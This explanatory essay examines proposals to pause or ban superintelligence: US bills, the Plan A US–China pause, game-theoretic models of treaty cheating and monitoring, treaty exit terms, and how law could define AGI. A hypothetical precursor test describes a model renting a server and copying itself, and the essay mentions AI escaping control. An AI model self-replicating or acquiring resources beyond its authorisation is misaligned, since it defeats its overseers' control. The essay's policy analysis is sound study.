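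On 3 November the Democrats won the House and the Senate. The next day, Ansari called for the party to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. In local votes on 3 November, most voters opposed AI data centres. These results are weak evidence of support for the bill, because people also object to data centres over electricity bills and noise.

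A bill lapses if it has not passed by the time a Congress ends. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again. They would then have friendlier committees, but a majority does not guarantee a law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. The sponsors would almost certainly need Republican votes as well as a united Democratic Party.

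President Trump would probably veto a ban. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He may not have meant the kind of system that Sanders wants to ban, because he was announcing that government documents would call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes measures against risks to national security. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that the administration relies on voluntary arrangements, such as a process Trump created in June for companies to share frontier models with the government before release.

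Some Republicans want more than this. Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, attended an AI conference with Sanders in September. That month, ten representatives from both parties asked House leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, but they did not ask for a ban. A narrow restriction on self-improving AI therefore has a better chance of passing than the full bill, although it too would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

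## A US–China pause with an end date

Sanders and Casar would pause American development first and seek agreements with other countries afterwards. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, starts with a deal between the United States and China. The project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Its scenario, called "Plan A", follows the deal year by year as the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group means this as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast that the scenario assumes the government does what he and his colleagues advise.

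### Where Plan A stops

Under the timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters.

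Development continues between the deal and the pause, but more slowly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Each government regulates its own companies. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the main shared rule as "Total Research Transparency", under which frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

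Plan A would have both countries stop once they reach what the group calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which surpasses human scientists in every field. Such a system would be AGI by almost any definition in use. It would probably also count as superintelligence under the Sanders and Casar bill, which defines the term as AI that exceeds people in most domains. Plan A therefore lets both countries build systems that the bill would outlaw and that MIRI wants to prevent.

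The restart in 2040 isn't guaranteed. The pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. The proposal does reject a complete and permanent halt, which it calls Plan S. The main worry seems to be that such a halt would eventually break down and the race would resume at full speed.

### Cheating and collapse

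Plan A is meant for governments that don't trust each other. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two sides would trace 98.5% of AI chips to sites that both of them audit. According to the website Algorism, each country would also install devices in the other's data centres to enforce pauses on training, and would put its newest computers where the other could reach them. A government that broke the deal could expect to lose those computers, an arrangement the plan calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

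*Additional research for Plan A* estimates that if China prepared for a year before the deal, it could still divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. The middle estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about a week by Epoch AI's figures. Even so, modelling quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives a secret project only about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040, partly because it would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

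The same modelling gives about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then. An open collapse is therefore the more likely failure, and the damage would depend on what both countries have accumulated in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises the plan for holding back software while the world keeps building computers. If the deal then failed, companies could turn all that hardware to AI research at once, and progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that an ineffective pause could leave the world worse off than before, but still argues that a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

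The team would let hardware grow because algorithms leak to secret projects but chips don't. If lawful developers have far more chips, a secret project falls further behind, as long as it can't copy their better methods. This makes sense against a small hidden project, but it offers no protection if a whole country leaves the deal with its data centres. In that case, the plan relies on the threat to destroy computers. A version of Plan A that limited chips more tightly than algorithms would reduce the danger, and the team is open to studying one.

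Another criticism, made in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the deal has no procedure for making decisions. Suppose American researchers conclude in 2039 that alignment is solved and Chinese researchers disagree. Seeing each other's work would help each side understand the other's evidence, but it wouldn't settle who was right. A defender of the plan replied in the essay's comments that governments would have to handle such questions case by case, and that this would still be much better than the present situation. That may be true, but the two countries could still disagree about when the pause should end.

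### Why a secret advance gets faster during a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of a pause like Plan A's. He asks how much time a country would have to respond if its rival secretly resumed work, and how that time changes as the pause goes on.

His model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. The more there is to copy, the faster it copies. If the leader stops, the follower therefore moves quickly at first and then slows down as it runs out of things to copy. If the follower's own research keeps a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is

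T = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the follower's rate of progress from copying divided by its rate from its own research, both measured when the leader stops. If δ is 13.2% and *u* is 3.9, a follower that was only six months behind takes ln(4.9) / 0.132, or about 12 months, to catch up.

By this reasoning, the United States could pause alone for about a year before China overtook it, twice as long as Scher and colleagues thought. But Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project's judgments and fitted his model to them, so the model shows how both could be true but isn't evidence that they are.

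If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but factories keep making chips. In Gan's baseline, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root. After two years, a follower that secretly restarts has 16 times as many chips as at the beginning, and its research runs four times as fast. It now needs 5.74 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. Comparing only the two countries' best models would not reveal this faster catch-up.

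### The price of deterrence

A longer response time makes cheating riskier, because inspectors have more chances to discover it before it pays off. Gan expresses this as a game between the two governments. He values a country's survival at 1 and control over the technology at a further 4, which the countries split equally if neither gains a decisive advantage. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After subtracting the costs of development and delay, a country gets the following:

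| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2, if the rival doesn't respond in time | 1.0 |

For instance, if two countries both pause, they have a 90% chance of surviving. Each values survival at 1 and its half of the control at 2, so its expected payoff is 2.7, minus 0.2 for waiting, or 2.5. Both do far better by pausing than by racing, but each does better still by secretly advancing while the other waits, so without monitoring both would race.

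If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, its rival resumes development and both are back in a race worth 1.0. If they don't, the cheating country gets 3.2. With a 32% chance of being caught, it can expect about 2.5, the same as it would get by complying. Inspectors therefore need to catch only about a third of secret advances to remove the incentive to cheat, provided that governments care only about average results.

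Many governments would want more protection than that, since two out of three secret attempts to advance would still succeed. Even on the first day, making four out of five fail would require about 2.4 times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for at Gan's prices.

The model's other limit is that the burden of monitoring on each country must be smaller than the country's gain from avoiding the race, which here is 1.5. Combining the two limits gives a minimum response time of 6.89 months. With less time to respond, the countries would have to inspect so intensively that they would rather race.

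| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Value of complying, after paying for enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 neither country would choose to keep cooperating. Cooperation makes sense for both only until month 18.9. Even before then, Gan shows only that cooperation can hold, because racing remains the rational choice for both governments if each expects the other to race.

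### What lengthens the pause

Gan tried many changes to the baseline. These are some of the results:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart after catching a cheat | 10.9 |
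| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, the chance of catastrophe falls by about a third if the follower matches the leader's safety work for as long as both comply. He applies that reduction to the 10% chance in his game, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to about 2.6. Both countries are then less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for inspectors.

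Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so the baseline covers less than a third of it. The figure of 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring depends on Gan's assumption that the pause lasts 36 months. At month 31.8, the planned restart is so close that a country that cheated wouldn't have time to catch up, and his game no longer applies. If his equations are extended to a longer pause, cheaper monitoring alone would sustain it for a little over three years, and cheaper monitoring combined with shared safety research would sustain it for about three and a half. By month 60, the follower could catch up in roughly five weeks.

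These dates are not forecasts. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. Small changes can matter a great deal. When he used the risks from his own simulation, in which racing has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country that caught the other cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race. The threat to restart therefore deters nobody until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. The agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. With a much lower risk of catastrophe, it can hold for only a few days.

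The model also differs from Plan A in ways that could make the time to respond to cheating shorter or longer under the plan. Gan freezes both countries when AI can automate the engineering work behind machine learning, whereas Plan A would freeze them at top-expert level, where he assumes that the same computing power produces research ten times as fast. Plan A's open research would also leave the two countries nearly equal, which shortens the time to respond in his model. But he lets a cheating follower use its entire research programme, whereas under Plan A most of its chips would be in audited data centres. A secret project would therefore be much slower, though a country that openly expelled the inspectors would not be slowed.

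In Gan's baseline, if the follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and nobody reacts, it overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first. A breakout is therefore dangerous only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as disabling its rival's data centres. If all that counts is reaching top-expert AI first, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

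The model's explanation for the shrinking window depends less on guesses than any other part of the model. If computing power grows while everything else stands still, a later cheat moves faster than an earlier one. Stopping that growth would keep the window from shrinking. The MIRI draft would let its council limit how many chips the world makes, which suits a long pause better than Plan A's deliberate build-up. Such a limit would also leave people with fewer chips for running the AI they already have.

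### When pausing serves a state's own interest

Gan assumes that both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, examines that assumption. The paper responds to critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which had warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Two of the seven authors, including Anthony Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the kind of moratorium the paper defends.

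In the model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state can win safely, lose safely or suffer a catastrophe along with everyone else. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth less the greater the winner's advantage, falling to zero when that advantage is at its maximum. The harm from losing control of a superintelligence can be far greater than 1, because extinction is worse than losing a competition. The assumed risk of catastrophe is 15% from racing and zero from pausing.

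A pause is in a state's interest when the expected harm from losing control exceeds what the state could expect to gain by racing. As a simplified example, with odds that are not from the paper, suppose the rival has paused and winning is worth 1. If the state also pauses, it has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If it races, it has an 85% chance of winning and a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is worth 0.85 minus 15% of the harm from losing control. Pausing is better when that harm is more than about 2.3 times the value of winning. If the state thinks the risk of catastrophe is only 5%, the harm has to be more than nine times the value of winning.

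Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, depending on the cost of losing control and on how far one state is ahead.

| Situation | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | A catastrophe would be so costly that racing offers neither a real gain |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but fears pausing while the other races |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a small chance to overtake |
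| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |

They find that Preemption is most likely when the states are nearly level. Gan also finds near-equals hardest to restrain, but his reason is that they have less time to respond. A pause is easier if the winner would gain a smaller advantage. It is also easier if there is some doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. This could be a problem for Plan A, because by 2035 both governments would have watched AI overtake their best scientists and would have little reason for such doubt.

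The model's weakest assumption is that governments can only race or pause completely. The paper defends this as the way governments really decide, but two of the four situations, Trust and Subversion, depend partly on it. A government could also choose to develop superintelligence more carefully. Suppose losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good, and a careful programme has an 80% chance of beating a paused rival and a 3% risk of catastrophe. In the simplified example, racing is worth 0.1, pausing 0.5 and careful development about 0.63, so the state has good reason not to race but still doesn't pause. In his pacing proposals, Amodei tries to find this kind of middle course.

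They also set aside verification, the main difficulty in the Trust case, where each state would gladly pause if it could be sure the other would too. And they accept that governments act on their perception of the danger. They cite opinion polls, expert statements and the 2023 open letter to show that concern is rising, but these are only indirect evidence of what heads of government think.

### What China and the United States might gain

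In both models, China and the United States want roughly the same things. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that this is true of China. He thinks its leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under an international regime that would expose sensitive research and limit their armed forces. A Chinese government with these priorities might accept a limit on American development but refuse inspections at home.

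China might also sign in bad faith. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog argued that China would gain from a deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that counts only the chance of the secret project succeeding. But China would also have to slow its own companies and let American inspectors into its data centres, so signing for this reason would be attractive only if it expected to lose the race otherwise.

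American interests depend on the same expectation. The defender of Plan A who replied to the essay on decision procedures thought that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal and the United States would have more. Both countries may want a deal only for a short period, and judging by the models, that won't be when they are level. The team would like the deal to start as early as possible, because secret projects become more dangerous once AI is speeding up research. But it expects political will to grow later, when AI has had larger effects on the world. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

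### How an agreement ends

A government deciding whether to sign will want to know how it can withdraw. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich looked for guidance in eight treaties or treaty regimes. Four concern nuclear arms: START, the non-proliferation treaty, the newer treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. The other four cover warships (the Washington Naval Treaty), biological weapons, climate change (the Paris Agreement) and the ozone layer (the Vienna Convention and its Montreal Protocol).

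None of them sets out criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Some arms treaties have had an expiry date, as START did after 15 years, but the date doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed. Leaving out such criteria makes sense for nuclear weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. An AI agreement is different because most people who propose one hope to build the technology eventually.

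Finke assumes an agreement like that of Scher and colleagues, with a cap on training compute. NATO members and China have signed it, some weaker states haven't, and the signatories have no means of switching off one another's chips. He expects them to raise the cap in steps, and calls whatever triggers a step a "relaxation condition". A condition that ends the whole agreement is a "termination condition". He judges both by four standards, in this order of importance:

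1. Accuracy: the condition should be met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies try to meet it on paper or others try to keep the limits in place for their own reasons.
2. Sovereignty: states should keep a plausible way out if they change their minds about the risks.
3. Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether someone has met the condition.
4. Precedent: earlier treaties should have used something like it successfully.

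The first and third conflict. It is easy to check that ten years have passed, but that is weak evidence of safety. Progress in alignment is much stronger evidence, but experts will disagree about how to measure it.

Developers who expect a fixed-term pause to lapse could stockpile chips and data while it lasts and then restart at full speed, much as Belrose predicted for a temporary pause. A renewal date would also let companies and lobby groups concentrate their efforts on a single vote.

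Asking a council of experts is more accurate, but the signatories would have to decide what to ask. If they ask for the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, a government more worried about unemployment may reject the answer. The question is clearer if the council has to certify solutions to a fixed list of scientific problems. The list could include a mathematical proof that an AI meets its safety requirements. Researchers have proposed such proofs but don't know how to produce one for a powerful system.

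Finke recommends that the signatories agree to pause for a fixed period and set up a new organisation at its start. When the period ended, the organisation would specify the conditions under which development could safely proceed. This would give researchers time to learn which conditions would work well. Because governments would have to sign before knowing what conditions they must meet, he would let them withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

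Signatories would have to give four months' notice before withdrawing. He chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to match the signatories and started building a data centre, a signatory bound for longer could be overtaken. Most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites require longer notice. Miotti and Wasil's draft requires six months, and MIRI's requires twelve.

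Even four months, however, is a long time for a country responding to a cheat. If it had to wait out the notice period before restarting, the delay would use up much of the response time in Gan's model. At his baseline costs, cooperation could hold only until about the fourth month of the pause. The notice period therefore shouldn't apply when a country is responding to a proven breach. International law already lets states suspend a treaty after a serious violation, but the treaty would need to say who decides that one has occurred.

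### When a pause becomes a ban

Some people want no relaxation condition, because they think nobody should ever develop certain kinds of AI. Finke points out that international law allows this. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no exit clause normally ends only when all its parties agree. A party can't withdraw on its own unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, though it can also appeal to a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. He thinks the most likely example is an outsider about to overtake the signatories.

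With two hundred parties, one refusal would keep such a treaty in force even if every scientist thought AI was safe. Although its drafters might sincerely call it a pause, it would work as a ban, because what happens if nobody takes a decision matters more than the label.

| Proposal | What has to happen before the restriction ends | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 open letter | Six months pass | It ends |
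| The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill | The government staffs a new department and writes clear rules | It continues |
| The MIRI draft | The United States and China amend the agreement | It continues |
| Plan A | 2040 arrives and researchers have solved alignment | It continues |
| Finke's recommendation | A new organisation sets conditions and someone meets them | It continues |

Of these, only the open letter's pause would have ended automatically. When Finke's fixed period runs out, the limits remain and the organisation starts setting conditions for lifting them. If it can't agree on conditions, or requires a proof that nobody can produce, the cap could last for decades. Plan A's restart also depends on whether researchers solve alignment during five years in which they can study top-expert AI but not build anything stronger. They would have much more capable AI to study than under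 the MIRI draft, whose 10²⁴ FLOP limit rules out even new models as capable as today's. Plan A's pause is therefore less likely than the MIRI draft's to become permanent.

Finke's terms include a right to withdraw. A great power that no longer believed in the danger could declare extraordinary circumstances and leave in four months, however strict the conditions for ending the agreement were. A treaty with that clause can ban AGI only for as long as the United States and China both want it to. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by requiring a departing country to disable its chips and by leaving it open to attack afterwards, but neither government is likely to accept those terms for itself.

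## Defining the forbidden system in law

Before a government can punish anyone for building AGI, a court or an agency has to decide that a particular system is AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft once had to plan for that decision in a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The definition in OpenAI's charter, based on economically valuable work, gave neither company a way to tell when that had happened. They reportedly agreed instead to define AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors about $100 billion. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to check any declaration by OpenAI. The clause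 apparently ended in April 2026, when a new agreement made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technical progress.

The companies may have dropped the clause for ordinary commercial reasons. But both had good lawyers and knew the models well, and they still replaced the concept of AGI with a profit figure and then with a committee's judgment. A criminal court has to apply the definition in the statute and can't renegotiate it.

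Legislators would have many definitions of AGI to choose from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers that AGI is "not a single, well-defined threshold but a family of related concepts". Some definitions concern paid work, others acting independently, automating scientific research or transforming the economy.

### A lawyer's case against banning an outcome

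A lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, and who posts on the LessWrong forum as Katalina, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) that many campaigners poorly define what they want to ban. She objects to proposals that would ban anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. If the law identifies a forbidden system by extinction, she says, the rule can't apply until extinction has happened, and by then no court is left to enforce it.

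A ban on AI that "could lead to" human extinction would prohibit creating a risk, which courts already punish in cases such as dangerous driving. But a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could kill everyone even though it has not harmed anyone, and the developer would call experts to say it couldn't. A ban on human-level AI has a milder version of this problem, because it applies only once the system exists, and the developer can then dispute that it has reached human level.

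tsvibt (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, had asked whether vague definitions are really an obstacle, since the law uses them all the time. Katalina's answer is that society can absorb the errors. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic for a few people, but a court that wrongly clears a dangerous AI might get no second chance. She also compares an AGI ban with tax law. Multinationals stay just inside the rules, with audited books to prove it, and in her estimate get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. An AGI ban that companies could avoid to that extent would be useless.

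She expected such a ban to copy Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which forbids companies to sell or use certain systems, such as those for social scoring. Companies may still build these systems internally, and the penalty is usually a fine, which a rich company can treat as a cost of doing business. That forecast has not held so far. In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would cover development and allow prison sentences, though neither has become law.

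Like Aguirre, Katalina wants strict liability, but for crossing the line rather than for causing harm. Her best precedent is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets regulators fine a company for poor security before anyone has stolen data. EU product liability law, another of her examples, fits less well because it applies only after a defective product has harmed someone, though victims don't have to prove carelessness.

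Strict liability is also fairer for some prohibitions than for others. A company decides how many chips to run and for how long, so it is reasonable to hold it liable for exceeding a compute limit, even by mistake. But it can't reliably predict which abilities a model will have, so strict liability for a forbidden ability would punish some companies for bad luck. A defender of strict liability could reply that a company unwilling to take that risk shouldn't start the training run.

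### Precise rules and vague ones

In the replies to *The Problem with Defining an AGI Ban by Outcome*, one reader doubted that most proposals define AGI by outcome, since those he knew of used limits on computing power or chips. Katalina conceded that her claim was too broad and said she had campaigners in mind. The reader was largely right about the detailed drafts, since Miotti and Wasil, Aguirre and MIRI all rely mostly on compute for enforcement, even where they also define AGI or superintelligence by what it can do.

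Another objector, a lawyer in Tokyo, thought vagueness could be a strength. Japan's tax authority, he wrote, leaves its lines ambiguous and penalises companies that exploit a loophole in bad faith. It publishes answers to companies' questions but doesn't consider itself bound by them if someone abuses them. An AI regulator could do the same. Katalina feared that companies would then move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. He answered that any worldwide ban would have to deal with that problem.

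His model would probably suit a regulator that can only fine companies or refuse them licences. It is much less suited to a law with long prison sentences, because criminal law generally requires that people can know in advance what it forbids. Drafters must therefore choose between a precise rule, which helps companies find the gaps, and a vague one, which courts may refuse to enforce with severe penalties.

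### Four ways to draw the line

| Line | What it covers | What it misses | Who must prove what | What a developer knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Any system that reaches the stated level or danger, however its makers built it | Systems just short of the level, and the work that leads up to them | The government, that the system is AGI | Little, because the level may become clear only after training |
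| Precursor capability | Any system with a listed ability, such as copying itself to other computers | Dangerous abilities that are not on the list or that tests fail to reveal | The government, that the model has the ability, or the developer, that it lacks it | Something, from tests on earlier models |
| Training compute | Every run above the limit, including harmless ones | Capable systems below the limit, and improvements made after training | The government, how many operations the run used | Almost everything |
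| Kind of research | Forbidden work at any scale, before a system exists | Permitted research that unexpectedly leads to AGI | The government, what the researchers were working on | A good deal about listed methods, much less about new ones |

Of these lines, only one based on an outcome describes what people fear, but describing the outcome more clearly doesn't make it easier to test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, describes superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. This definition is more specific than most, but nobody could run the comparison.

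Katalina would ban precursor capabilities, such as the ability to self-replicate, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. She models this on nuclear law, citing thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

These numbers are weaker precedents for a ban than she suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the two weights as estimates of how much material could make one bomb, which helps it decide how closely to inspect. A country may lawfully own far more under inspection, as Japan does with plutonium. The missile figures come from export guidelines that governments follow voluntarily. The nuclear thresholds are a better precedent for using precursors to decide whom to inspect. They also rest on physics, whereas nobody knows how much skill at deception, or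 how much computing power, makes an AI able to escape control.

Chemical weapons law offers a closer precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids toxic chemicals and their precursors unless someone holds them for a permitted purpose and in a suitable amount. It also lists chemicals that factories must declare. A newly invented poison is therefore illegal as a weapon even if it isn't on the list, while most factories know exactly what to report. An AI law could likewise combine a broad ban with a list of abilities to test for, as ControlAI's draft bill does. The comparison is weakest on the question of purpose, because a pesticide maker can show what its chemicals are for, but a general-purpose model has no single use that would prove it harmless.

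A list can also be precise but cover the wrong things. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons named particular models and features, and magazines holding more than ten rounds. One of Katalina's readers thought many of the features were largely cosmetic and the ban left more powerful hunting rifles on sale. Legislators could make the same mistake if they chose AI abilities by how frightening they sounded.

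The main decision about a compute limit is who may change it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on testing AI defines an advanced system solely as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That rule would give developers years of certainty but make it hard for officials to respond to a sudden advance. As an example of such an advance, one of Katalina's readers noted that about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000. None of the main proposals' compute limits would have applied to work that cost so little.

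A ban on a kind of research can apply before anyone has trained a system. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, suggests that China ban self-improving AI in exchange for access to the world's chips on equal terms with the United States. But officials have to be able to recognise the forbidden research. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer as a better way to translate languages. A regulator who judged that work by its stated purpose would have allowed it, and the transformer became the basis of ChatGPT.

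Under Article VIII of the earlier version of MIRI's agreement, from *If Anyone Builds It*, a research controls division would tell scientists whether a project is restricted before they start it, much as some tax authorities give advance rulings. The division could also change the definition later, so its answers might not stay reliable.

Another of Katalina's readers would put the burden of proof on developers by treating every system as AGI unless it is a "Verifiably Incapable System". A developer might show that its model learned only from protein structures, for example, or get approval from a central authority. A critic replied that, by this logic, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon. That objection isn't decisive, because simple exemptions could clear nearly all ordinary software. The main burden would fall on developers of moderately sized general-purpose models, who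 would have to prove that an ability is absent, which tests can't fully do.

### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. The model performs at human level on most office tasks. It can keep accounts, answer customers and write simple programs, but it loses track of projects that last several weeks and makes mistakes with badly scanned forms.

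| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: AI that could cause human extinction | Lawful in practice | Nobody could prove that it meets the definition |
| Outcome: human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks | Probably forbidden | Office work covers a wide variety of tasks |
| Outcome: the full range of a well-educated adult's abilities | Lawful | It fails at some of them |
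| Outcome: better than people in most domains | Lawful | It equals people but rarely beats them |
| Precursor: able to copy itself or acquire resources | Depends on the tests | An office assistant may be able to rent servers and make payments |
| Compute: no run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | It used five times the limit |
| Compute: no run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Lawful | It used half the limit |
| Research: no major new training methods | Depends on its history | The company may have used only published methods |

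The four outcome rules give different results even though everyone accepts the same facts about the model. Drafters also could not ignore its unevenness as a rare exception. *From AGI to ASI* says the abilities of real systems may remain jagged even as developers use more compute, so courts would regularly see models that are excellent at some things and poor at others.

The model's abilities could also change after the company sells it. For example, a customer might connect it to a calendar and a database that keep track of long projects for it. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, Sanders and Casar's first summary of their US bill, covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Such wording prevents a company from selling a model with one part missing and letting customers add it, but it also makes the company responsible for predicting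 how customers will modify the model.

For the precursor rule, suppose testers ask the model to rent a server and copy itself there. It succeeds in two attempts out of ten with basic software, and in eight out of ten when the testers let it keep notes. The company would report the lower result and the prosecutor would report the higher one, so the statute or the regulator would have to specify which software to use and how many successes count as having the ability.

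The two compute rules produce clear but opposite results before the run begins, and neither result depends on what the model can do. MIRI's draft would even presume that the company is aiming at superintelligence, even though its model can't reliably read a scanned form.

The research rule could apply differently to two companies that sold identical models. One might have followed published methods and broken only the compute limit, if there was one. The other might have invented a method that greatly reduced the compute it needed, and its researchers could have broken the law months before training started. Investigators might not be able to tell from the finished model how it was built, so they would need laboratory notes, code or a witness to prove the violation.

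### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, Brockman presented OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, to reporters. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Astra AGI, though he had already declared in March that AGI had been achieved, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

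The most impressive evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that an AI must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, found that ordinary people can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for keeping its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard test, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With OpenAI's system, it also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

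ARC Prize still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games in its test have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life. The two scores are a real example of the difficulty with the office model, because a law that set the line at 90% on this test would have banned or permitted Astra depending on the software around it.

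OpenAI's own definition gave no clear answer either. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares Astra with the charter and notes that it scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. These scores suggest that Astra was some way from doing most paid work alone, but they don't prove it, because they can't be compared with human performance unless people have taken the same tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on an independent test of work from 44 occupations. It also reports that OpenAI changed some published results after the launch, and that it lowered Astra's published rate of invented facts from 4.2% to 2.0% before restoring the original figure. A court that relied on a developer's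 own test results would need rules about which version to use.

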